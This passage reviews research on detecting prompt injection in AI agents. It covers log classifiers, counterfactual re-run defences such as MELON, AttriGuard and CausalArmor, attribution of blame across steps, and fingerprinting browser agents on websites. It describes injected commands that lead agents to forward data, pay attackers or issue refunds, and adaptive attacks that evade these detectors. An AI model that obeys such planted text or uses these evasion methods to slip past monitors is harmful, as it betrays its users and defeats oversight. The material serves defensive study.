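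The fake invoice contains a false fact but no command, so an agent that pays it is still planning its own steps towards the user's goal. A detector that reported an injected instruction would be wrong, even though the payment is fraudulent.

Another reason a list of approved recipients has trouble with data-flow attacks is that the user and the attacker may want the agent to email the same person, as they did in different tasks within one of the office tests. Progent, a system that enforces fixed rules of this kind, blocked 97.7% of attacks in Sequeira and Iqbal's collection but also stopped 30.8% of benign runs.

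### Rules from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns only what normal runs look like, so it can be trained without attack examples. It uses logs from a gateway between the agent and its tools. The logs contain each tool's inputs, outputs and position in the sequence, and the agent's instructions and reasoning can stay private.

One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. The system first works out which tools must run before others. For example, the agent must analyse the symptoms before it refers anyone, but it can refer a patient to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The system then cuts each run into short pieces that each end in a single referral. A language model summarises similar pieces as a rule, such as sending patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics.

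To pass, a new run must be made of pieces that appeared in earlier runs, and the contents of those pieces must satisfy the rules. For example, a run in which the agent refers a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails because it breaks the rules, even though its pieces have all appeared before.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces from the clinic agent, and the same numbers from an agent that files purchasing requests. Half of the abnormal traces had calls in an unfamiliar order, and half had a familiar order but contents that did not fit. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system caught 141 of the clinic agent's 150 traces with an unfamiliar order and 148 of its 150 with contents that did not fit. Without the rules, the same model caught 120 and 113, respectively.

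This shows that a detector can catch a changed argument when the arguments have to agree with each other, as a symptom and a department do. Knowing that a payment is for an electricity bill doesn't narrow down the right account number, so the same method would probably do worse on the altered payment.

Liu and colleagues report precision (the share of alarms that were correct) instead of a false-positive rate. Their figures fit a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. If the set was balanced that way, the false-positive rate would be between 3% and 8% with the two best language models, and about 36% on the clinic agent with the weakest, Gemma 3 27B. The quality of the rules depends a good deal on the model that writes them.

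The detection rate was similar in a trial at a technology company, where the system caught 132 of 140 disturbed sequences. The company's testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the findings. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this trial. An agent that follows a fixed order is also about the easiest kind to write rules for, and a general assistant that does something different every day would have far fewer regularities.

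An alarm from this system means that a run was unusual. Liu and colleagues' definition of abnormal cases includes a user asking for something outside the agent's job and an accidental tool error, such as a triage tool matching a cough to psychiatry. The operator would still have to find out whether an attacker was involved.

### Adding the agent's reasoning

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) give their classifier nearly everything an operator could have: the agent's stated reasoning, the tool names, the arguments, the results and a list of the user's contacts. The classifier labels each step as well as the whole run, so an operator can see where an injection entered and which actions to undo.

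The classifier was trained and tested on *AgentDrift*, 12,536 short runs generated by one model, Llama 3.3 70B. In a banking example, the agent looks up the fees for a loan. The result includes a supposed policy that applicants' sensitive information must be sent to an outside address for review. In the next step, the agent adds that address as a beneficiary.

The collection also contains two kinds of run that should fool a crude detector. In one, the agent reads an injection and refuses to follow it. In the other, the agent does an innocent task that looks suspicious, such as handling a genuine security warning. In 1,722 test runs on tasks absent from training, the classifier caught 763 of 775 attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary runs, 2.9% of the suspicious-looking ones and none of the 218 refusals.

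Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared it with a simple classifier that counts steps, outside recipients and suspicious words. The difference was largest where the attacker had influenced only a step or two:

| What the agent did after reading the injection | Test runs | Caught by simple classifier | Caught by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served the attacker for the rest of the run | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
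| Served the attacker briefly, then resumed its task | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Continued its task and obeyed later | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

These are the best figures of any detector here, but the data may have made the task easier. Each run came with an invented user, employer and set of contacts, and runs that shared these details tended to share a label. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a lookup table that used only these details, and nothing the agent did, would be right 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common label. The classifier reads text that contains the invented names, so it could have learned to rely on them too.

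The classifier can't have relied on company names alone, because in 98.7% of attacked runs it also identified the exact step that carried the injection, and a company's name doesn't indicate which step that is.

The agent's recorded reasoning may help more. In the banking example, the agent writes that there is a security requirement and that it should therefore send the customer's information. *AgentDrift* reports that the agent gives an explicit and specific reason in the refusals. A real agent might not give a reason, and the operator might not have access to any reason it gave.

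*AgentTracer* (2026), which uses logs to trace an injection back to its source, provides some evidence that this matters, because it worked less well without the agent's reasoning. With full logs, it could sometimes follow an attack across sessions. If a bad action depended on a saved note, it searched older logs for the call that had written the note. In more than 85% of 45 such cases, it found where the injection had entered. For the poisoned memories that Leong studied, finding that entry point would be far more useful than knowing that a lookup came before an email.

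### Attackers who know the detector

There is almost no evidence about adaptive attackers, who know the detector and adjust to it. Leong tried to test one that disguised the destination address in four ways, but none of the 1,016 attempts made the agent leak anything, so there were no successful attacks to test the detector on.

Sequeira and Iqbal's system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks with each of three wordings of the injected text, which suggests that rewording does little to evade it. But their decision trees never read the injected text for its meaning, so an attacker who knew this would look for an action whose arguments had an innocent-looking source rather than reword the text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that carefully imitated behaviour could get through.

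The company testers in Liu and colleagues' trial mostly disrupted the order of the agent's steps, which the system was built to detect. An attacker who knew this would presumably keep the order intact.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran no adaptive test, but the 12 attacks their classifier missed suggest where such a test might start. In 11 of them, the hijacked agent took an internal action that involved no outside recipient, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder. Nine had no readable instruction at the step where the injection supposedly entered, so some of these misses may be mistakes in the data.

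The log of an agent freezing a card doesn't show whether it would have done so without the suspect text. To investigate this, He et al. rerun the agent with that text weakened.

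## Re-running the agent without the suspect text

If an operator has kept an agent's full context, a researcher can do a counterfactual re-run, which means running the model again from the same point with one input removed or weakened. If the assistant in the running example always forwards the tax statement when a planted command is in its context, and never does without it, then the command caused the action and the assistant did not plan it on its own.

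One re-run can mislead, because models choose partly at random. If the assistant would forward the statement in 70% of runs with or without the command, there is a 30% chance that it won't forward it in a single re-run, which would wrongly suggest that the command was the cause. A forwarding rule in the product's code would send the statement whatever text the investigator removed, so the investigator should first check that a model produced the call.

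Researchers have built this test in two opposite forms. MELON hides the user's request and flags actions that the agent takes anyway. AttriGuard keeps the request, weakens the commands in outside text and flags actions that disappear. Both run before the harness executes a call, so they can block it, but an investigator could apply the same tests to a stored context afterwards. These are the results one would expect in three versions of the example:

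| Why the statement went out | User's request hidden | Outside commands weakened |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email told the assistant to send it | Still sent, so flagged | Not sent, so flagged |
| The accountant mentioned that it was missing, and the model decided to send it | Not sent, so allowed | Still sent, so allowed |
| The user said to do everything in a to-do file, and the file said to send it | Still sent, so flagged | Probably still sent, so allowed |

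### Hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent stops depending on its user. If A is the next action, T the user's task and O the tool results so far, then after a successful injection

P(A | T, earlier actions, O) ≈ P(A | O)

In ordinary work, the left side is much larger than the right, because an agent that doesn't know the task is unlikely to guess the next step.

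In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral one, which asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. Deleting the request worked less well, because a model that sees only a series of tool results may continue the pattern with arbitrary calls. Given the neutral request, the model should summarise an email that contains only facts without calling any tools, but make the attacker's call if the email contains a planted command.

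The second run often reaches the attacker's task sooner, since it has no user task to finish first. MELON stores every call from the second run and compares each new call in the real run with all of them. It compares calls by meaning rather than word for word, and compares emails only by recipient. It raises an alarm only when the real run proposes a matching call, so an agent that reads an injection and ignores it can continue working.

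Zhu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks, using 629 attack cases and four wordings of the injected text. With GPT-4o as the agent, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) fell from 16.1% to 0.24%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%.

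MELON wrongly flagged nine of the 97 attack-free tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue, fairly, that these tasks are real security risks. But nobody had injected anything, so an investigator who took a flag as proof of an attack would be wrong.

Across three models, 66 attacks with the most effective wording got past MELON. In 73% of them, the attacker wanted the agent to write something to its user, such as advice to buy an expensive product, which MELON missed because it compares only tool calls. In another 15%, the agent already had the information the attacker wanted, so the real run skipped a call that the second run made.

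Zhu and colleagues also prove that the error rate would shrink exponentially if each action were decided by a vote across many different neutral requests. The proof assumes the votes are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time.

### Weakening the commands in outside text

AttriGuard, the system that He and colleagues built, changes the outside text instead. They define the "control effect" of that text on a tool call c as

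CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call in the real context, and p₀(c) is its probability in a context where the outside text still supplies facts but no longer steers the agent. Suppose the assistant would forward the tax statement with probability 0.8 in the real context and 0.001 in the weakened context. The control effect is log 800, or about 6.7. If the probability of drafting a reply falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, the control effect is about 0.06.

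Companies that sell access to models rarely reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model once on the weakened context and checks whether the call appears again. AttriGuard does not ask the agent for its reasons, because a hijacked model can invent a justification.

AttriGuard copies all of the earlier actions from the real run, replaces only the tool results with weakened versions, and asks the model for the next action. If the second run started from the beginning instead, it might read the emails in another order or write several drafts at once, and by the sixth step the two runs would differ for reasons unrelated to the suspect text. An investigator using this method should start from the first suspicious call. If the copied history already includes the assistant fetching the tax statement for the attacker, the model may go on to send it even without the command.

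A second language model weakens the text at one of three levels. The mildest turns code-like text into ordinary prose, so a data entry with an amount of 100 and a recipient X becomes a sentence stating both. The middle level also turns commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. The strongest also removes claims that one action is necessary for another, such as a claim that a payment is needed to unlock a file.

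He and colleagues tested the grades on GPT-4.1 mini with their most detailed attack wording:

| Version of AttriGuard | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest weakening | 12.2% | 76.5% |
| Middle weakening (the default) | 0% | 70.6% |
| Strongest weakening | 0% | 67.7% |
| Middle weakening, but calls must match exactly | 0% | 64.7% |
| Agent always works from the weakened text | 0% | 61.8% |

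The last row shows why AttriGuard runs the model twice. Rewriting loses details the agent needs, so the agent works from the original text, and AttriGuard uses the weakened text only for checking.

The fourth row shows the downside of comparing calls too strictly. By default, a call passes if the second run called the same tool with the same arguments, and fails if the second run didn't use that tool. If only the arguments differ, another language model compares the two calls in light of the user's task. It should accept a differently worded summary but reject a new recipient.

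In the middle grade, the rewriting model is instructed to delete any passage that presents itself as a message to an AI assistant. The two most effective attack wordings in the tests were messages of this kind that claimed to come from the user and addressed the model by name. This makes the 0% a little less impressive, because some of AttriGuard's success may come from deleting a familiar form of attack rather than from weakening commands in general.

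### AttriGuard's results

The main tests covered four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, attack success fell to 0% for static attacks, whose wording doesn't change in response to the defence. He et al. report that ordinary task completion fell by about 3%, but by about 20% for Llama on travel tasks. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and every legitimate call has to reappear in a re-run.

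AttriGuard used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about three times as long. CaMeL, which plans the agent's steps before reading any outside text, also stopped every attack. But with Gemini it completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.4% for AttriGuard.

AttriGuard did less well on the second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 17% on Gemini to 52% on Qwen, down from 52% and 86% without a defence. He et al. attribute many of the remaining successes to test cases in which the user asks for the forbidden action. AttriGuard correctly traces those actions to the user, but the benchmark counts them as successful attacks.

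In a harder test, He and colleagues let an adaptive, automated attacker try up to 200 wordings on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attacker had a description of the defence and could learn which calls it had blocked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard, set to its strongest weakening. It succeeded in 29.5% against PromptArmor, which has a language model delete suspected injections, 52.5% against PIGuard, a trained text classifier, and 82.0% against MELON, which had stopped every static attack on the same cases.

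This is much better evidence than any of the log classifiers has against an attacker who knows the detector, but the test was small and AttriGuard's own developers ran it. The 6.6% is four of 61 cases, so the true rate for this attacker could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. Raising the limit to 500 wordings didn't increase AttriGuard's rate, though MELON's rose to 90.2%.

All of the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker's program had reduced the command to a hint that more information was available there, and the agent followed it as a plausible part of its research. Weakening the commands had no effect because the hint contained almost no command to weaken. By the definition used here, such a visit is close to the agent's own planning, even though an attacker arranged it.

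### Comparing support from the user and from outside text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, avoid generating a second action. They take the call that the agent has already proposed and measure how much its probability falls when they leave out one part of the context. For a proposed call Y, a context C and a part X, the support from X is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

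They calculate this for the user's request and for each tool result, and divide by the length of the call so that long calls don't automatically receive large scores. CausalArmor raises an alarm if

support from a tool result > support from the user − τ

With τ at its default of 0, any tool result with more support than the user's request triggers an alarm. A larger τ makes the system more cautious.

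Suppose the assistant's call to send the tax statement has a probability of 0.5. Without the user's request, the probability would be 0.4, and without the planted email, it would be 0.0005. The user's support is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, while the email's is log(0.5/0.0005), or 6.9. If the call is 20 tokens long, dividing by its length gives scores of 0.011 and 0.35, so CausalArmor flags the email.

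A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates the probabilities, because the companies behind the largest models usually don't provide them. CausalArmor runs this check only before important actions, such as sending a message or a payment. After an alarm, a language model removes instructions from the suspect text, CausalArmor hides the agent's reasoning since that text arrived, and the agent chooses again. The reasoning is hidden because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's instruction as part of its plan. When it wasn't hidden, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

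On AgentDojo, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of the standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 32.5% to 0.6%, and ordinary tasks took 1.3 times as long. The completion rate for those tasks rose slightly with this model but fell by six or seven percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. On DoomArena, an attacking model rewrites a shop's product database in response to the conversation, but it does not adapt to the detector. CausalArmor reduced the success rate of this attack on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

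Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread an instruction over several tool results so that no single result gives it much support. They think this would be difficult, since some passage usually has to turn the background story into an order. A test that removes one result at a time could also miss two planted emails with the same command, because either email alone would be enough to trigger the action.

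### Alice, Mallory and the difference between influence and authority

MELON, AttriGuard and CausalArmor all measure influence, meaning what shaped an action. Whether the user authorised the action is a separate matter. In August 2026, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, showed how easily the two come apart. Their example is a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice:

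| Version | Source of the account number | Recipient | Authorised by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's message | Alice | Yes |
| 2 | A legitimate bank tool | Alice | Yes |
| 3 | Text returned by a tool | Mallory | No |

The first two payments are identical, and the user wanted both. In the second, the agent needs the tool's answer to pay Alice, so the answer necessarily influences the call. That doesn't mean the bank tool's output should be allowed to determine who receives the money.

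CausalArmor's formula shows why this causes trouble. Removing the tool's answer also removes Alice's account number, so the model would have to guess the digits. The probability of the correct call then drops sharply, and the tool result appears to support the call very strongly even though there was no attack.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a chat workspace and adding someone to a calendar event. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they reconstructed its score from the published description and calculated it with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The score was the support from the user minus the support from outside text, so a lower score looks more like an attack.

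Moving one necessary detail from the user's message to a legitimate tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. With the threshold at zero, this change could turn an allowed action into a flagged one in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

The score did contain some information about attacks. Changing the recipient from Alice to Mallory, or making the equivalent change in the other cases, lowered it by a further 0.53 on average with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But the harmless change had about twice the effect of the harmful one, so no threshold separated the two well. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold to produce no false alarms, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

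These cases were artificial, but the same thing happens in ordinary tasks. In 25 attack-free benchmark tasks, the user's request provided the most support for 75% of important actions when it contained the necessary detail, but for only 16.7% when the agent had to look the detail up. Sequeira and Iqbal reported the same pattern with their provenance graphs.

A false alarm in CausalArmor does less harm than a blocked payment, because the system cleans the text and lets the agent try again. In the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered cleaning, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. Ahad and colleagues don't claim that the tasks then failed. But that many false alarms would make the score nearly useless by itself to an investigator who wants to know where an action came from.

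### AttriGuard on the same cases

In principle, AttriGuard should handle Alice's payment better, since the weakened text is supposed to keep her account number. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on the matching unauthorised ones:

| What happened to the proposed call | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the second run made an identical call | 70 | 138 |
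| Passed after review by the language model | 57 | 15 |
| Blocked after review by the language model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked without that review | 1 | 1 |

AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that AttriGuard is more likely to block authorised actions, but there is no sign that AttriGuard distinguishes the two groups.

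The reviewing model blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But most unauthorised calls never reached it, because the second run had produced the same call and AttriGuard treats identical calls as safe. Ahad and colleagues could not establish whether remaining traces of the attacker's text caused the second run to repeat these calls.

They also ran complete tasks, in which the agent could continue after a block. They ran each of the 14 tasks five times with AttriGuard and five times without it under each of three conditions: no extra text, extra text that agreed with the user, and extra text that contradicted the user. With contradictory text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it, a statistically significant difference. The authorised outcome occurred in 38 of 70 runs without AttriGuard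 and 47 of 70 with it, but this difference could be due to chance.

These results are compatible because an agent can continue its task after a call is blocked. With contradictory text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the user didn't get the authorised outcome in any of those runs. A defence can therefore reduce harm considerably even if its individual verdicts are poor evidence of where an action came from.

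The live tests also exposed a bug in AttriGuard. When every tool result in a step came back empty after a block, AttriGuard skipped its check on the next step. This let 18 of 168 important calls through unchecked, and two of them produced the unauthorised outcome. A small code change fixed the bug in a controlled test.

An explicit check of authority catches the payment to Mallory without a re-run, because the user named Alice as the recipient. It wouldn't catch a forged tool result that gave Mallory's account number as Alice's. He and colleagues accept that re-running can't establish whether such content is genuine.

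AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to the most influential text, is closer to such a check, but it also made errors in Ahad and colleagues' test. It flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones when outside text agreed with the user, but all 48 actions when the text contradicted the user.

One difficulty is that a payment involves several decisions. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, propose tracing each one separately. In their example, an agent cancels a flight. It called the cancellation tool because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, and it took the booking number from the customer's first message. For Alice's payment, an investigator could likewise trace the choice of recipient to the user and the account number to the bank, then ask whether each source was entitled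 to supply that detail.

The method scores each earlier passage by how much it affects a small model's preference for the action and how relevant it is to the investigator's question. This takes three passes through the model, compared with an average of 41 for leaving out one passage at a time. With one small model, the method ranked the correct source first in 57% of cases, compared with 32% for leave-one-out, but with another it did worse than leave-one-out, at 38% compared with 45%. The full system, which combines three small models and uses a larger one when they disagree, identified 64.5% of sources correctly. It finds passages in the record that support an action, but does not show that they caused it.

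### Which step caused the failure

After an incident, an investigator may know that an agent did something harmful but not which step to examine. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a customer message containing a planted command to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls issue_refund and writes a confirmation. The harmful call is easy to find in the log, but it only carried out a decision made in the previous step.

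Causal Agent Replay tests a step by keeping everything before it, having the same model make that choice again, and letting the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times. If the original run ended in a refund but only 20% of the reruns from step two do, the effect of that step is 80 percentage points.

However, restarting at step one, the order lookup, also makes the agent repeat its decision at step two, so the harmless lookup appears to have the same 80-point effect. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is the last point at which a new choice by the agent could have prevented the refund.

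Some failures happen only when two bad steps occur together. Redoing each step separately then makes both appear fully responsible, so the total blame exceeds 100%. To divide the blame, Shah uses Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case with two jointly responsible steps and one irrelevant one, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and approximately 0. The total was 0.909, compared with the correct value of 0.91.

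Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers. The tools were simulated, which avoided the risk that re-running a real refund would pay the customer again.

Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) found that even a simple artificial case can have two defensible answers. The case had four steps: two that did nothing, a retrieval that largely determined the outcome, and a tool call that followed the retrieval 90% of the time. One of the steps that did nothing always had the same measured effect as the retrieval, which confirms that the size of the effect isn't enough to identify the cause. In 60 trials, Shah's rule chose the tool call every time.

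Mahale then kept the random part of each later choice the same as in the original run. The useless steps now had no effect, and the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 trials. Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's finds the step whose own choice made the difference. An investigator needs to decide which of these matters before assigning blame. Under either method, a score of zero doesn't rule out a step as the cause, because the retrieval also scored zero in about one run in ten.

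Mahale adds that repeating a choice reveals nothing if the model always chooses the same way. This is a serious limitation for injections, because if the agent obeys a planted command every time, 100 repetitions will produce 100 refunds and the measured effect will be zero. The investigator has to change the text instead. Shah's system can also do this by replacing a tool result or editing the context, so that the agent faces the same decision without the command.

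A website that the agent visits can't re-run it, and has to work from the clicks, typing and pauses on its own pages.

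## Fingerprinting agents, scripts and people on websites

Websites have recorded clicks, typing and pauses for about two decades, mainly to keep automated programs out. These records can now identify several well-known agents within a few minutes, and sometimes the language model behind an agent. They are much less useful for distinguishing a model that is making choices from a script that uses the same browser software.

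### From two kinds of visitor to three

An early defence against bots was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people could solve and the programs of the time could not. As programs improved, researchers turned to how visitors behave. A simple script waits the same amount of time between actions and clicks the same coordinates on every visit. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), a paper on making phone agents act more like people, lists both among the classic signs of a bot. A person pauses for varying lengths of time and moves the mouse pointer along an uneven path.

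These methods for separating people from scripts assumed that every visitor was one or the other. An agent fits neither category well. It may pause for a different length of time at each step and find a new route when the page changes, as a person would, but its clicks often come from the same automation software that scripts use.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to sort visitors into people and bots, then tested them on sessions in which Claude used a browser. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of these sessions as human, a more elaborate one 34.5%, and a random forest 30.0%. The fourth classifier flagged every session as a bot, but only because the sessions happened to lack scrolling and mouse events. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the classifiers with agents as a third category, the classifiers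 missed none of the agents.

### How agents type, scroll and click

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It tested seven agents on a website built to record every key press, scroll and mouse event. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source systems, Browser Use and Skyvern. The three tasks were booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, and 56 students did the same tasks in 546 sessions.

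Typing differed most obviously:

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average pause between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Direct insertion, with typing for the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct insertion, or typing when told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
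| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasting | – | – |

ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to the element they needed, probably because the harness had given the model the page's code. Others moved down in stages, as if looking at one screenful after another. None of them moved the mouse pointer across the page between clicks; it appeared directly at the next target.

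Many of these habits come from the harness, not the model. Skyvern's published code sets a pause of 10 milliseconds between typed characters, close to the 9.5 milliseconds the website measured. Browser Use clears each text field before filling it, which explains why it triggered about twice as many "field changed" events as the other agents on the flight form. The model may have mattered in one case, the forum task, where only Claude changed its method when the agents were told to type their reply instead of pasting it.

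A classifier that used 50 features of this behaviour scored 0.9994 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Adding browser properties such as fonts and screen size raised the score to 1.0000, while those properties alone gave only 0.82. The classifier's accuracy levelled off after about a minute of activity with both kinds of evidence, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone.

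The combined classifier flagged no people as agents, but its test set, a fifth of the data, contained only about 109 human sessions. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3% could easily make no errors in a sample that small. If one visit in 100 came from an agent, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 270 people for every 100 agents it caught. The students were also a narrow sample, and people who navigate by keyboard, fill in forms with a password manager or use a touchscreen might look much more like agents. Each student contributed several sessions, so an ordinary random split would put the same student's sessions in both the training and the test data.

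The classifier was less reliable on a task it hadn't been trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser properties included, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores are averages over all seven agents and the students, so they don't show how many of the errors were people mistaken for agents.

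### Agents and scripts in the same browser

*FP-Agent* included no conventional scripts, so it doesn't show whether its classifier can distinguish scripts from agents. It may not, because a script written with Playwright, the automation tool that Skyvern uses, can also make the pointer appear at its target and fill in text instantly.

Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers could identify every agent from just how often mouse events occurred and how many clicks had no pointer movement before them. The researchers had expected agents to be recognizable by their timing, a long pause while the model works and then a burst of actions, but the classifiers didn't need it. The two mouse features reflect the way Playwright generates events. When agents replayed cursor movements recorded from real people, the classifiers still caught all 524 sessions, because other events that a physical mouse produces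 were missing. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from browser automation and is not evidence of reasoning.

If so, a real Playwright script should trigger the same alarm. The experiment couldn't test this because its "bots" were 5,000 sets of numbers drawn from statistical distributions, not recordings of programs. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read articles, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

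In June 2026, two groups published comparisons that did include real programs without a language model. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) compared six agents with human visits and with Playwright, Selenium and Puppeteer, three widely used tools for scripting a browser. For each of 1,370 visits, they recorded the network address, the settings the browser used to open its encrypted connection, and properties the browser reports about itself, but not behaviour.

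| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encryption settings | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

The classifier mostly learned how each product sets up its browser, so its labels don't show whether an agent planned its actions or followed a script. ChatGPT Agent was the only visitor with a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and it always reported 13 processor cores. Skyvern was the only one that used Microsoft Edge. The scripting tools stood out mainly because of navigator.webdriver, a flag that a browser sets when software controls it. A site can read all of this before the visitor clicks on anything. If Skyvern replayed a saved workflow without consulting a model, it would still run Edge on a machine with 32 cores, and the classifier would presumably still label the visit "Skyvern".

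*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) added behavioural data to the network data. Six agents completed 30 sessions each on a site with seven test pages, and 30 people used the same site. A classifier using only the behavioural data identified every agent and every person correctly. Since only 30 people took part, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%.

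Request timing alone gave 85.7% accuracy over whole sessions. It did worst on people, with an F1 score of 0.54. It also performed poorly early in a visit, with an overall score of about 0.3 after the first few requests.

The conventional programs in this experiment were three web crawlers, which download pages and follow links. They never ran the code on the pages, so they produced no clicks or typing, and Kang and colleagues left them out of the behavioural comparison. Such crawlers are easy to recognise, but the experiment didn't include the harder case of a script that logs in, fills in a form and presses a button.

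The study's design helps to show what the classifier was recognising. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the differences among those three must have come from their harnesses. The researchers also dictated the plan, requiring every agent to visit the same pages in the same order and interact once with each, so perfect identification didn't depend on the agents choosing their own routes. One very crude difference was that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 sessions, and the classifier's features included which pages the visitor had opened. Kang and colleagues did not test evasion.

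*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) is the most direct attempt at the script question. Xu and Li ask how a website could get evidence that a language model took part in an interaction, meaning that the model's output helped to interpret information, choose an action or write a response. They collected 720 visits in which 12 people, six kinds of bot and three agent set-ups did shopping tasks. On tasks absent from training, four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy.

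This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons because the bots were working programs and the test tasks were new. But there were only three agent set-ups, and the classifiers may have learned to recognise those set-ups instead of the presence of a model. Xu and Li point out that a script can pose as an agent by running through software made for agents, such as Browser Use. Because a site normally has access only to the interactions and not the computation behind them, they also tried giving visitors a test that only a language model should pass.

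Research on eavesdropping suggests that agents differ from simple scripts in what they choose to look at. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025) studied how well an eavesdropper can use encrypted traffic to guess which website a person is visiting. Classifiers trained on a script's traffic were right less than 10% of the time on human traffic, while those trained on traffic from language-model agents were right about 80% of the time.

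Over several minutes of browsing, the agents resembled people far more than the script did, even though agents' keystrokes are nothing like a person's. But the script only followed links and did nothing on the pages, while Song and colleagues had given their agents invented personalities to make them browse realistically. A more elaborate script would probably narrow the gap.

### What commercial detectors let through

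Wang and colleagues also tested the free version of Cloudflare's bot protection with its controls against AI bots switched on. It fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's public list of bots. The other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents kept working because they were running in a browser on the researchers' own computers.

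The comparison between *FP-Agent*'s seven detections and Cloudflare's one favors *FP-Agent*, because its classifier had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target crawlers that collect text for AI companies, and Wang and colleagues did not test the paid product.

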